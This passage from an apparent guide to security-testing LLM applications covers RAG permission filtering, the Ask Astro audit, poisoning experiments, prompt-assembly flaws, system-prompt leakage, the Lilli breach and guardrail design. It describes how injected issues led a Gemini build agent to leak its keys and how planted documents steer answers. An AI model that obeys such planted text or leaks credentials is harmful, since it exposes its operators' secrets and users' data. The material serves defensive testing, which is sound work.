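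{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

Here *θ* is a threshold for relevance and *P* is the permission rule. Ordinary vector search applies only the first condition.

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested the second condition with three invented departments that had 100 documents each. In each of 300 probes, a user from one department asked for another's documents. Between 98% and 100% of the probes returned forbidden text without a permission check, and none did with one. Because every probe asked for something the user should not have, the first figure measures how often deliberate attempts succeed rather than how often ordinary questions cause a leak.

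They also ran 90 probes containing prompt injections. Without the check, 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden documents, and with it none did. The permission rule uses the user's identity and the document's owner, so the wording of a question can't change its result. A tester can therefore test the rule in a few runs, like the limit on the reset tool. Looking up the user and applying the rule took about 19 milliseconds, while the call to the model took several seconds. Arceo and Narsing also found no leaks when the check ran in the user's own software, but it has to run on the company's server because a user who tampers with their own software can skip it.

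Arceo and Narsing state the assumptions behind the result of zero: the login system identifies the user correctly, every document is labelled with the right owner, and the database applies the filter it receives. In practice, the labels are the most likely to be wrong. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, reports that one group of defences remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels at random. Even a perfect filter would let through a severance letter labelled "handbook", so a tester should also sample stored passages and compare their labels with the originals.

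Filtering first can lose answers too. Large stores use approximate search, which follows links between similar passages instead of comparing the question with every passage. According to *RACORN* (2026), one such method finds fewer of the right passages as the filter gets stricter, and its recall collapses when less than 1% of the store passes. The user then misses an answer, but no secret gets out. When the filter leaves so few passages, the database can compare the question with each one directly. If the contractor may read 100 of 10,000 passages, that takes only 100 comparisons.

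Developers also have to decide where to put the filter. Many write it into each function that queries the store. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that with *n* tools and *m* tables of protected data, there are on the order of *nm* places where a programmer can forget the filter. Six tools and eight tables give up to 48. If the filter is missing, the search returns records it should have excluded, without an error message. The alternative is row-level security, in which the database adds the filter to every query, so a tool cannot omit it.

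Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared the two approaches on 50,000 documents. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries when the database did the filtering, a difference of two queries. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 1,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, so the experiment alone cannot show that one approach is safer. The better argument for row-level security is that the filtering has to be correct in only one place instead of 48.

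Neither approach deals with text already given to the model. Arceo and Narsing warn that earlier passages stay in a conversation without another permission check. If the employee who left HR keeps her morning's chat open, the salary letters are still in its context window, even if the search now excludes them. The application should recheck permissions for every stored passage on each turn, or start a new conversation when a user's rights change.

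*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping the most sensitive documents in a physically separate collection that an ordinary search cannot reach. The number of collections would grow quickly if every combination of access rights needed its own, so the book's example separates only the restricted class and uses labels for the rest, with a second filter after the search as a backup. The helpdesk assistant could do the same, with personnel files in one collection and everything else in another.

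### The Ask Astro audit

Permission checks at query time don't restrict who can add text to the store. NVIDIA gives the example of a store that includes a user's email, where anyone who knows the address can add text by sending a message. Planting text in a store to change later answers is called poisoning. An attacker can aim such a message at one person and one topic, which makes it extremely difficult to detect.

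The fullest public account of a test for this problem is Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, from 2024. Ask Astro is an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs, and about products from the company Astronomer. Trail of Bits chose it partly because its code was good and well documented, and partly because Astronomer published it as a reference for others to copy, so any weakness in its design was likely to appear in other applications.

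The first of Ask Astro's two workflows fills the document store. Scheduled jobs download official documentation, the company's blog, user-contributed source code from a public registry, discussion threads from GitHub, where programmers report problems, and questions and answers from the forum Stack Overflow. Astronomer's *ask-astro Apache Airflow* documentation also lists a Slack troubleshooting channel and describes how the jobs split each document into smaller pieces. The pieces go into Weaviate, a vector database that gets an embedding for each one from OpenAI.

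The second workflow answers questions. A model first writes two rewordings of the user's question to improve the chance of finding the right documents. Weaviate then searches by cosine similarity. A reranker, a second model that scores each document against the original question, reorders the results. Another model call removes documents that seem irrelevant, and a final one writes the answer from what remains.

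Strangers can write to several of these sources. Trail of Bits considers this a desirable feature of RAG because people want answers drawn from forums and comments. It also argues that no algorithm can perfectly judge whether a forum post is misleading, so any useful store will eventually contain some bad text. Its four findings concern what happens once that text is in the store.

The most serious finding, rated high, was that documents stayed in the store after the originals disappeared. The scheduled jobs collected documents from each site but never checked whether those from earlier runs still existed. Someone who knew the schedule could therefore carry out a front-running attack, using several fake accounts to post a convincing thread shortly before a run and deleting it shortly after. The forum's moderators would have only minutes to see the thread, but the chatbot might keep using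 it for months. Ask Astro made this worse by treating forum posts as no less authoritative than official documentation. Its only safeguard was to skip Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or less.

A second finding, rated low, concerned code that removed boilerplate from GitHub threads. The code could delete far more than intended, so a later commenter could remove everyone else's comments from the stored copy. It also joined the title, authors, dates and comments into one block of plain text, so a comment laid out in the same way could pass for a separate thread by different people. Trail of Bits classes this as split-view poisoning, in which the stored version differs from the one people reviewed. More generally, the attack works because a web page's owner can change it after a curator has approved it. The term comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a study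 of training data by Carlini and colleagues.

The low rating seems lenient. A common way to protect a document store is to give more weight to statements by the vendor's own staff, but Trail of Bits points out that forged author names defeat this protection.

The third finding, rated medium, was a coding bug in the library that Ask Astro used to query Weaviate. The library mishandled certain combinations of quotation marks, which allowed an attack similar to SQL injection. An attacker could read data this way but not change it, and Ask Astro's own documents were already public. The bug was dangerous for a company that kept a public chatbot and an internal one on the same database, because a single query could fetch documents from both.

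The last finding, rated low, was prompt injection. A user could make the rewording step produce many questions or very long text, which would run up costs or use up the account's limit. The injection couldn't produce false answers, because the rewordings only guided the search. Astronomer told Trail of Bits that it already limited the rate of requests in production.

Ask Astro's developers fixed the processing of GitHub threads, and Weaviate's maintainers fixed the library. Trail of Bits mentions no fix for the other two findings. It attributes the missing deletions mainly to Ask Astro's purpose, since people don't expect a reference implementation to have a moderation team. That is fair to the developers, but companies that copied the design would have copied the gap too. The only finding about instructions to a model was rated among the least serious, and the most serious finding would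 remain with any model because the fault was a missing step.

### How well poisoning works in experiments

The audit showed that strangers could plant text, but it did not measure how often planted text changes an answer. Researchers have measured this many times, and their results range from nearly always to hardly ever, mostly because their set-ups differed.

The best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, planted five texts for each target question in stores of millions of documents. It produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% to 97% of the time, according to the summary in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026). But the system also retrieved five passages per question, so the planted texts could fill the whole context. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that this tests whether a model bases its answer on planted texts when it is given no others.

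Korn planted one document per question among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and compared four systems built on the same model, GPT-5-mini. Before the attack, the top ten results for each of the 921 questions included a correct passage. Korn scored each system only on the questions it had answered correctly before the documents were planted. An attack designed to discredit the correct sources succeeded 81.9% of the time against an ordinary RAG pipeline, 43.8% against an agent that could search repeatedly, and 24.4% against a system that wrote code to compare about 2,600 passages.

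That is a large effect for a change in design alone, although Korn notes that the last system had far more correct text to counter the planted document, so its advantage may come from the extra evidence rather than its reasoning. The figure for a fourth system, in which separate models debated each document, was 45.5%, but that system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with a clean store.

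A planted document has no effect until the pipeline retrieves it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier experiments for skipping this step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the malicious one. In their tests on 11 collections, ordinary questions never retrieved unmodified planted instructions. When they tuned the text to resemble a particular question, retrieval was close to 100%. In one test, a single tuned email led an assistant based on GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in over 80% of trials.

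Korn's results look quite different at first. He also planted plainly written false passages, with no tuning, and the ordinary pipeline retrieved about 61.5% of them. The content probably explains the difference. A false statement about passwords resembles a question about passwords, whereas an instruction to send data somewhere resembles hardly anything an employee would ask. In the helpdesk assistant, a colleague's wrong advice would reach readers without any skill, but it would take some skill to get hidden commands retrieved.

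The rest of the pipeline can also weaken a poisoning attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) first ran three earlier attacks against a simple search, with success rates of about 84% to 96%. They then split documents into pieces and added a reranker, as production systems usually do, and the rates fell to between 12% and 37%. Splitting scatters the planted text, and rerankers rank passages higher when they answer the question by themselves. An attack that the researchers adapted to these steps succeeded about 89% to 96% of the time. Reranking is worth having because it improves answers, but the drop in the older attacks is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who expects it.

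Other changes to the search show the same pattern. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), combining keyword search with embeddings stopped every attack of one class, but 20% to 44% of attacks designed for both kinds of search succeeded. The samples were small, with 25 cases in the confirming experiment.

Competition from correct documents seems to help more. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets, each with two enlarged versions that contained more passages with the right answer. One of the strongest attacks, which Korn also used, succeeded 88% of the time on one standard set, 50% on its medium enlargement and 20% on its large one. On another set the figures were 96%, 66% and 44%. Detection did little by comparison. A filter that looked for statistically unusual text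 left the attack's success rate at 89% on the first set. The best defence, which combined several methods, reduced it to 4% there, but the system then answered only 70% of the questions correctly.

A company can use this by keeping several good documents that answer each common question. Doing so will not help with obscure questions that only one document answers, and many questions about a company's files are of that kind.

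These experiments assume that an attacker can write to the store and knows what question will be asked. Both assumptions are realistic for the helpdesk, since any employee may add documents and people ask the same things every week. Nie and colleagues' main attack also relied on having models similar to the victim's, which is plausible when the company uses well-known components and less so otherwise.

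The tests may understate the risk. Most of the questions came from public sets of general knowledge, so a model may have learned the right answer in training and resist a false one. Planted text might succeed more often on questions about the company's expenses policy, which the model hasn't learned. The tests may also overstate the risk, because most of the models are old or small by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues found Claude models markedly more resistant than the rest. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for any particular company. The comparisons between designs are more useful, and a tester can repeat them on a copy of the helpdesk with a few harmless false documents.

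### Removing what the source has removed

Front-running relies on a missing deletion, and the repair is ordinary engineering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every passage carries the identifier of its document. When a document changes, the application deletes all its old passages before inserting the new ones. When a document disappears, it deletes them all. To find out what has disappeared, each run can compare two lists:

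to delete = (identifiers in the store) − (identifiers at the source)

If Ask Astro had made this comparison every night, it would have removed a thread that had disappeared from the source within about a day, instead of keeping it indefinitely. Documents can also carry an expiry date, so that any the comparison misses are still removed. To test deletion, the tester can add the marked document, wait for the connector to copy it, delete the original, and keep asking about its contents until the system stops returning them.

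Deleting a passage may not remove every trace of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that its influence can survive in cached prompts and in summaries that a model wrote while the passage was in the store. Xu and colleagues add that the passage can also survive in backups, and advise keeping a record of every deletion so that restoring a backup doesn't bring it back. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that a deleted record can continue to distort which passages later searches return, because the index built some of its links around that record. The deleted text itself no longer appears, so this affects search quality more than secrecy.

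Trail of Bits stresses that copying deletions works only if somebody deletes the original, and forum moderators may not share the company's aims or sense of urgency. The audit therefore recommends that people continually review the store itself.

The application can also hold new documents back until somebody or something has checked them. Xu and colleagues compared ways of doing this. Checking everything first meant that no unchecked document ever appeared in a search, but harmless documents took 6.3 seconds to become available, against 3 milliseconds when they appeared at once. Their own proposal shows a new document immediately and hides it again if the check has not finished by a deadline. If *T* is the time allowed and *δ* the delay in hiding a document, the time for which an unchecked document stays visible, *E*, has an upper limit:

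*E* ≤ *T* + *δ*

When checks were running late, the deadline cut the median number of times that searches returned poisoned documents from 34 to 7. The deadline applies only to unchecked documents, so a poisoned document stays if the check wrongly approves it.

A news service might need its documents within milliseconds, but a helpdesk does not, so it is better off checking them first, even if a person does it and it takes a day. A waiting period would also prevent front-running, even without any detection. If a forum post has to stay online for a week before it enters the store, its author can no longer hide it from moderators by deleting it after twenty minutes.

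### Recording where each passage came from

A provenance record states a passage's source, author, version and time of arrival, and is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If an attacker takes over an employee's account, the company can withdraw everything that account added without rebuilding the store. Xu and colleagues advise withdrawing everything from a source if its login is compromised, one batch if a single import looks suspicious, and a single document only if the problem is clearly limited to it. Choosing the wrong scope leaves related poisoned documents in the store or removes good ones.

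The record of who wrote a text has to be kept separate from the text itself. Ask Astro wrote author names into the same block as the comments, so a comment could forge them. If the code had stored the name GitHub supplied in its own database field, nothing in a comment could have altered it. The application loses this separation if it pastes the field and the text into the prompt as one string, so any rule that depends on authorship should run in ordinary code before the prompt is assembled.

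A provenance record can correctly show who wrote a passage even when the passage is dishonest. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an insider with valid credentials was as successful against a provenance check as against no defence, so they also require a content check. But content checks can miss the kind of planted text that *Factual Yet One-Sided* examines, which contains nothing false but misleads by presenting only one side. In the helpdesk, a colleague could add an accurate page about the one software supplier he favours. A record of who added it would at least let a reviewer ask why.

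### Keeping trusted and untrusted text apart

In Ask Astro, official documentation and forum posts shared the same limited space in the context window, so a stranger's post could displace the documentation. NVIDIA recommends keeping authoritative collections for particular subjects, such as HR, and controlling more tightly who may add to them. The helpdesk assistant could search only pages that the IT department wrote when answering password questions, and search the documents that any employee can add for everything else. A colleague's false advice about passwords would then never reach the model when somebody asks about them.

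NVIDIA also suggests letting users choose whether to search only their own documents, those from their organisation, or everything. This excludes documents shared by outsiders from most searches. Users must know which setting a question needs, so the narrowest setting should probably be the default. A guardrail can also check whether retrieved text is on the topic of the question.

Separate stores also need separate access permissions. The bug in Weaviate's library mattered only where public and private documents shared a database. The documents also have to stay separate when the application calls the model. If it puts results from both stores into one context window, the model is again only as trustworthy as the least trusted author.

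Separation has drawbacks in every case, and for email it can mean losing the feature itself. NVIDIA concedes that broad write access is hard to restrict because users often want what it provides. An assistant that summarises the day's mail has to read external mail, or the summary will leave out the customers and suppliers that the employee most needs to hear from. NVIDIA suggests letting users exclude external mail or treat it as a separate source, so that it doesn't mix with results from elsewhere. It also suggests limiting the damage in other parts of the application, for example by restricting which servers the chat page may load images from.

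The helpdesk assistant is in the same position, since its job includes opening tickets from outside email. The company can keep that mail out of the document store so that it never turns up in answers to unrelated questions. When an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's message, a separate model call can read only that message, with no other documents in its context window and no tools. A stranger who has planted text in the message can then falsify the summary but can't reach the personnel files. The drawback is that the employee can no longer ask one question across her mail and the company's documents, which some users would miss a lot.

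## What do tests reveal about how prompts are put together?

When an employee asks the helpdesk assistant a question, a few lines of ordinary code build the prompt. The code fills in a template, which is fixed text with named gaps, using stored settings, retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the new question. The model's provider accepts the result as separate messages, and the model is trained to prioritize the system message over the user message. Here is a short template for the helpdesk assistant, with the gaps in curly brackets.

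| Message | Line of the template | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| System | You help the staff of {company} with IT problems. | Administrators, through a settings page |
| System | Write in a {tone} tone. | Administrators, through a settings page |
| System | Staff may reset only their own passwords. | Developers |
| System | Tickets opened today: {ticket titles} | Anyone who emails the support address |
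| User | Company documents: {passages} | Any employee |
| User | Conversation so far: {history} | The employee, the model and anyone whose text the model has repeated |
| User | New question: {message} | The employee |

The developers included the ticket titles in the system message so that the assistant could recognise an outage. But the assistant opens tickets from incoming email and uses the subject line as the title, so a stranger can add text to the system message. The conversation history also needs checking, because if the browser sends the whole conversation back with every question, the employee can rewrite the assistant's earlier answers. Testers found this flaw in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot.

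### Outsiders' text among the instructions

The helpdesk's code pastes the ticket titles into the system message to form a single string, so no later step can detect that a stranger wrote part of it. The same flaw made Ask Astro's forged threads possible.

A tester can find these gaps by reading the template, and can confirm them by planting a different nonsense word in each source, such as an email's subject line, a document and an employee's display name. The tester then asks one question and searches the logged context window for the words. Their positions show which message each source reaches and whether the application recorded who wrote it. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, so the log may already exist.

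OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns against putting untrusted values in the developer message (OpenAI's name for the system message), where they give an attacker the most control, and recommends the user message instead. It also suggests reducing outside text to structured fields, such as a choice from a fixed list. The helpdesk assistant could recognise an outage from counts such as "VPN: 14, printing: 2", without the ticket titles. A separate model call with no tools could read each email and pick one of twelve categories, and ordinary code could reject any other output. A stranger might still get an email miscategorised but could no longer get a sentence into the system message.

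OpenAI says such measures greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it. The application should therefore also keep the pieces of the prompt in a list that records who wrote each one, and join them only when it calls the model. Code can then disable the reset tool whenever the list contains a stranger's text.

### A build pipeline that read strangers' bug reports

A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and releases a program. Some software projects have added agents to their pipelines to sort issues, which are problem reports that anyone can file on a public project. *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for Aikido Security, describes a flaw in one such pipeline, which belonged to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

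The pipeline copied each issue's title and body into the prompt of a Gemini model, which had tools for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The agent also had access to a key for the Gemini service, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and proposed code. Aikido made a private copy of the project with test credentials and filed an issue containing hidden instructions. The agent then wrote its keys into the text of the issue. On the real project, anyone could have read them there. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

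To block an older attack, the pipeline already passed the title and body through environment variables, which prevent a stranger's text from running directly as a system command. But the model still read the text and had tools to act on it.

Moving the issue text to a less privileged part of the prompt would probably not have been enough. Aikido also tested the GitHub version of Anthropic's Claude Code with a setting that lets people without write permission start the agent. Aikido could almost always leak a privileged token, even when the agent fetched the issue with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt. By default, both this product and OpenAI's equivalent run only for users with write permission. That default is more dependable than rearranging the prompt because ordinary code enforces it, although a project can turn it off with one line. For projects that must accept strangers'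 issues, Daelman recommends giving the agent fewer tools, validating its output before running it, and limiting which network addresses can use its tokens.

*GitInject* (2026), an academic study of agents in build pipelines, describes the same combination of outsiders' text and inherited privileges. It covers fully automated reviews, where the agent starts work on an outside contribution before any maintainer has approved it. How many projects are exposed is less clear. Aikido, which sells a scanner for this problem, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected but that it has confirmed a working attack on only some of the pipelines.

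### Secrets and access rules in the system prompt

Suppose the helpdesk's developers also put the ticket system's access key in the system prompt, so that the model can include it in tool calls. Any employee who gets the assistant to repeat its instructions then has the key. A tester looks for keys, passwords, database addresses and role names in the prompt template and in the values inserted into it. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* adds tool definitions to the search, since the model receives those too. The developers can fix the flaw by having ordinary code attach the key after the model outputs its call. The company should also replace the old key, because logs and saved conversations may contain it.

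Access rules are easier to overlook because they seem to belong in a system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who learns the figure gains very little if the payment system enforces the limit. But if only the prompt enforces it, a customer can exceed the limit by persuading the model to ignore it, even without having seen the prompt.

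To check for this, a tester lists every sentence in the template that forbids something. For each one, the tester sets the stub described earlier to output the forbidden call. If the action goes through, the sentence was the only control, as it was for the rule that staff may reset only their own passwords. The fix is to enforce the rule in code. The sentence can stay in the prompt, where it helps the model explain the rule to employees.

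### Is a leaked system prompt a vulnerability?

OWASP says in its 2025 entry that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It argues that the danger comes from what a prompt contains, such as a password, or what it replaces, such as a permission check. Hiding the wording also does little good, because an attacker can work out many of the rules from what the assistant refuses to do.

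Some developers publish their prompts. Willison (2024) noted in August 2024 that Anthropic had begun to include the system prompts for its Claude chat apps in its documentation. Anthropic still does this in part. For current models, its *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. This is good evidence that a system prompt can be public without causing a security problem. Some companies may still be unable to publish theirs, since a helpdesk prompt may name internal systems that a general chat app's prompt would not need to mention.

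In its August list, OWASP (2026) replaced this entry with a broader one, Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context window that users don't see. It treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks more effective. Leaked rules help an attacker write a better injection, and leaked tool descriptions show which calls are worth targeting.

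A test that only tries to extract the system prompt can also miss more serious leaks. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an exercise by the security firm Quarkslab against a customer-support assistant. The testers never obtained the system prompt in more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and all failed. Later attempts asked for output in a different format, and the assistant disclosed its tool calls, the results of its safety classifier and internal procedures written for support staff.

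El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. That seems right for the tool calls and classifier results, which the application has to produce but customers never need to see. The application can protect the internal procedures earlier, by not letting a customer's session retrieve them, but this works only if the assistant can answer customers without them.

The severity of a leaked prompt depends on its contents, and OWASP's 2026 scale runs from informational to critical. A tester can rate a leak by asking what the company would have to remove before publishing the prompt itself. The leak is worth a note at most if nothing would have to be removed. If the prompt contains an access key, the tester should report the key as the main finding, even if nobody has managed to extract it.

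### Prompts stored as ordinary data

The helpdesk's template sits in a database table so that administrators can change the wording without waiting for a new release, but anyone who can write to the table can change the assistant's behaviour for every employee. A programmer would normally need a colleague's approval to delete the rule about passwords from the source code, whereas deleting it from the table takes one database command.

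In May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's explanation that the change had bypassed its prompt review process. xAI promised further checks on its employees and began publishing the prompts so that outsiders could review changes. Publication helps only if the model receives the published text, so xAI still has to control the live copy.

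### How an automated tester got into Lilli

The best-known case of prompts stored as data is Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, which testers got into through a flaw in a web interface. More than 43,000 employees have access to Lilli, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. It is a RAG application much like those in the previous section. In an early 2025 interview with The Stack, a technology news site, a McKinsey executive described a pipeline with OpenAI embeddings, keyword search, a reranker and a final relevance check.

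CodeWall is a security startup that sells automated penetration tests. Its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he is its only employee (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). Price asked a model to suggest prominent organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws, and it suggested McKinsey. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's agent began testing Lilli, McKinsey's AI system, with no login and no inside knowledge.

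The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests. Twenty-two did not require a login, including one that saved employees' searches to a database. Its code handled the values in each request with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, but pasted the field names straight into the database command. The agent gradually worked out from error messages how the command was built, and after 15 attempts it was receiving live data. CodeWall says the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. Price put the cost at $20 in model usage.

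By CodeWall's count, the exposed data included 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files and 3.68 million document chunks, the passages Lilli searches for its answers. The agent also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, though it does not claim that its agent changed any.

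The number of writable system prompts is uncertain, although later accounts often mention "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall's own post counts 95 configurations in one place and says in another that the prompts could be rewritten. The Stack's report attributes the phrase to an outside commentator, Rajat Rai, and Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) repeats the number.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. CodeWall says that the next day McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked access to the documentation. CodeWall published its post on 9 March, and McKinsey published its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) two days later.

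### What McKinsey confirmed

| Point | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | 27 findings, including SQL injection without a login | "A vulnerability" |
| The repair | All unprotected endpoints closed the day after the email | Fixed within hours |
| Client data | Chats about client work readable without a login | No evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised third party accessed client data |
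| Amount of data exposed | Millions of messages and document chunks | No figures |
| System prompts | In the same database and open to rewriting | No mention |

The two accounts of client data may both be true. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, Kiledjian distinguishes between data an attacker could have reached, data somebody read, and data somebody took. CodeWall mostly describes the first, while McKinsey's investigation concerned access. Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of the quantities. The figures might be counts of database rows, which an agent can obtain without reading the contents.

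A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and "never at risk". Even if that is true, storing the files separately would not protect the text in the document chunks, because chunks in a RAG store normally contain copies of the documents' text.

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, which makes them somewhat more believable. But we also have only Price's word for that, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* notes that the hack serves as publicity for CodeWall.

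It is also doubtful whether this was a penetration test in the usual sense, which needs authorisation. Price says McKinsey's disclosure policy amounts to explicit permission to test within its guidelines. Kiledjian replies that such a policy is not blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed whether Lilli was in scope. The rules of engagement that NIST recommends would have settled what was permitted in advance.

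### An ordinary failure with larger consequences

In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, a co-founder of the LLM testing company Promptfoo, argues that the AI in Lilli had nothing to do with how the agent got in. D'Angelo attributes the breach to a familiar chain of missing logins, unsafe database commands and missing checks on which user may see which record. In this reading, the AI layer mattered because it made the consequences worse. Someone who can write to the database can alter the assistant's instructions or change which documents it retrieves, and the results would look like normal answers to employees.

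The root-cause test supports D'Angelo's argument about how the attack gained access. A different model in Lilli would have changed nothing, because the attack as CodeWall describes it went through the database and did not require manipulating the model. The second half of the argument is less certain, and D'Angelo states it as a conditional, because it depends on the prompts having been in the database, which only CodeWall reports.

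The unsafe database command looks like a coding bug. The developers parameterised the values, clearly to prevent SQL injection, but missed the field names. Parameterised queries cannot protect names, so the usual fix is to accept only names from a fixed list. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare on websites, and this variant is unusual enough for tools to miss. Price said that McKinsey's own scans and outside penetration tests had missed this flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also ran a widely used scanner, which did not find it.

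The missing logins are harder to classify from outside. A single unprotected endpoint would suggest that a programmer forgot a check, but with 22 out of about 200, it seems more likely that developers had to remember to add the check to each endpoint, which would be a design flaw. The fix would be to require a login on every endpoint by default and have developers list the exceptions, so that any endpoint they forget stays closed.

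If CodeWall's account is right, the prompts were stored where the web application could overwrite them, which is a design flaw. Closing the endpoints removed one route to the prompts, but another injection bug or a stolen database password could provide a new one. Neither McKinsey's statement nor CodeWall's timeline mentions moving the prompts, so this flaw, the part of the case specific to AI, may still be there.

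### Protecting the stored prompt

To examine the helpdesk's template, a tester first finds out which accounts can write to the table that stores it. On a copy of the system, the tester then uses the web application's database login to change one harmless word, such as the greeting. If the new greeting appears in the next chat, any injection bug in the application could rewrite the assistant's instructions. The tester also checks whether anyone received an alert and whether the old version is still available. CodeWall says an altered prompt leaves no log trail, but Kiledjian considers this too absolute because it depends on what the company's database records.

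The simplest repair is to keep the template with the source code, so that changes to it go through the same review and release as any others. If administrators need to edit it more often than releases allow, the application's login should have read-only access to the table, and a separate tool should handle edits. Wharton recommends version histories, integrity checks and a way to undo unauthorised changes. It also advises companies to ask after any breach whether someone altered the model's behaviour, since they may need to recheck answers employees have already relied on.

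An integrity check can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text and that changes if even one character does. When a reviewer approves a template, the company stores its hash *h* somewhere the application cannot write. Before each use, the application computes the hash of the template *t* and continues only if:

H(*t*) = *h*

The check covers the template but not the values inserted into it. An attacker who can edit the settings table could replace the one-word value for {tone} with a paragraph of new instructions. The application should therefore accept only a few fixed values for that setting, such as "friendly" or "formal".

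## What do tests reveal about guardrails?

The helpdesk assistant's two guardrails check the employee's message and the finished answer. Neither receives the supplier's email that the assistant reads or the tool call that resets a password. So a tester has to find out which text reaches a guardrail, as well as how often the guardrail classifies that text correctly.

### What each kind of guardrail can check

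An input classifier is usually a small model trained on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary messages. The application blocks messages that the classifier scores above a threshold. An output filter checks the finished answer, either with a similar classifier or by searching for fixed patterns such as card numbers. A judge is a second LLM that is given written rules and checks whether a text breaks them. Many developers also put rules in the system prompt and rely on the model to follow them.

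| Guardrail | What it receives in the helpdesk assistant | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The employee's new message | Instructions in emails and documents that the application adds later |
| Output filter | The finished answer | A password reset that has already run |
| Second model as judge | Whatever text the application passes to it | Anything outside that text, such as who is logged in |
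| Rules in the system prompt | The whole context window | Reliable information about who wrote each part |

An LLM judge can apply subtler rules than a small classifier, but it requires another model call, and the text it examines can manipulate it too. Pattern checks are cruder and more predictable. The *Guardrails Overview* from Drupal, a system for building websites, lists a pattern check, a limit on message length, and an LLM that decides whether a message is on topic. A tester can verify each of the first two in a single run. But the pattern check has a gap because it examines only the last chat message.

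### How GOV.UK Chat checks questions and answers

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions from guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it and describes its guardrails in unusual detail in a transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*. According to the record, ordinary code first searches each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.

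Every later check is a call to an LLM. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes one that outputs "pass" or "fail" depending on whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes another that sorts questions by intent and chooses how to respond, so that a greeting is handled differently from a question about tax. After the model has written an answer, one more call checks it against a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. The user receives the answer only if it passes.

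GDS added the answer check in 2024, after red teaming exposed problems that the team didn't think it could solve by rewording the prompt. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, compares a separate call for each rule with a single call for all of them. Separate calls make it easier to see what went wrong, but they are slower and cost more. A single call needs a complicated prompt, which may fail. The team chose the single call, partly to meet the deadline for a pilot, and noted that it would have to watch the rate of false alarms.

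The Government Digital Service (GDS) post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts among the roughly 26,500 questions people asked in two pilots. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.6%. It is also unclear how GDS identified the attempts. If it counted the messages that its guardrails flagged, the 508 would exclude any attempts they missed. GDS doesn't claim that the system is immune. The AI Security Institute and a separate security check both found it resilient, but both warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

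Much of the system's safety comes from other parts of its design. The document store holds only published guidance. GDS first removes types of page likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages. The chatbot also takes no actions for its users. A successful jailbreak could therefore embarrass the government but couldn't reveal anyone's tax record.

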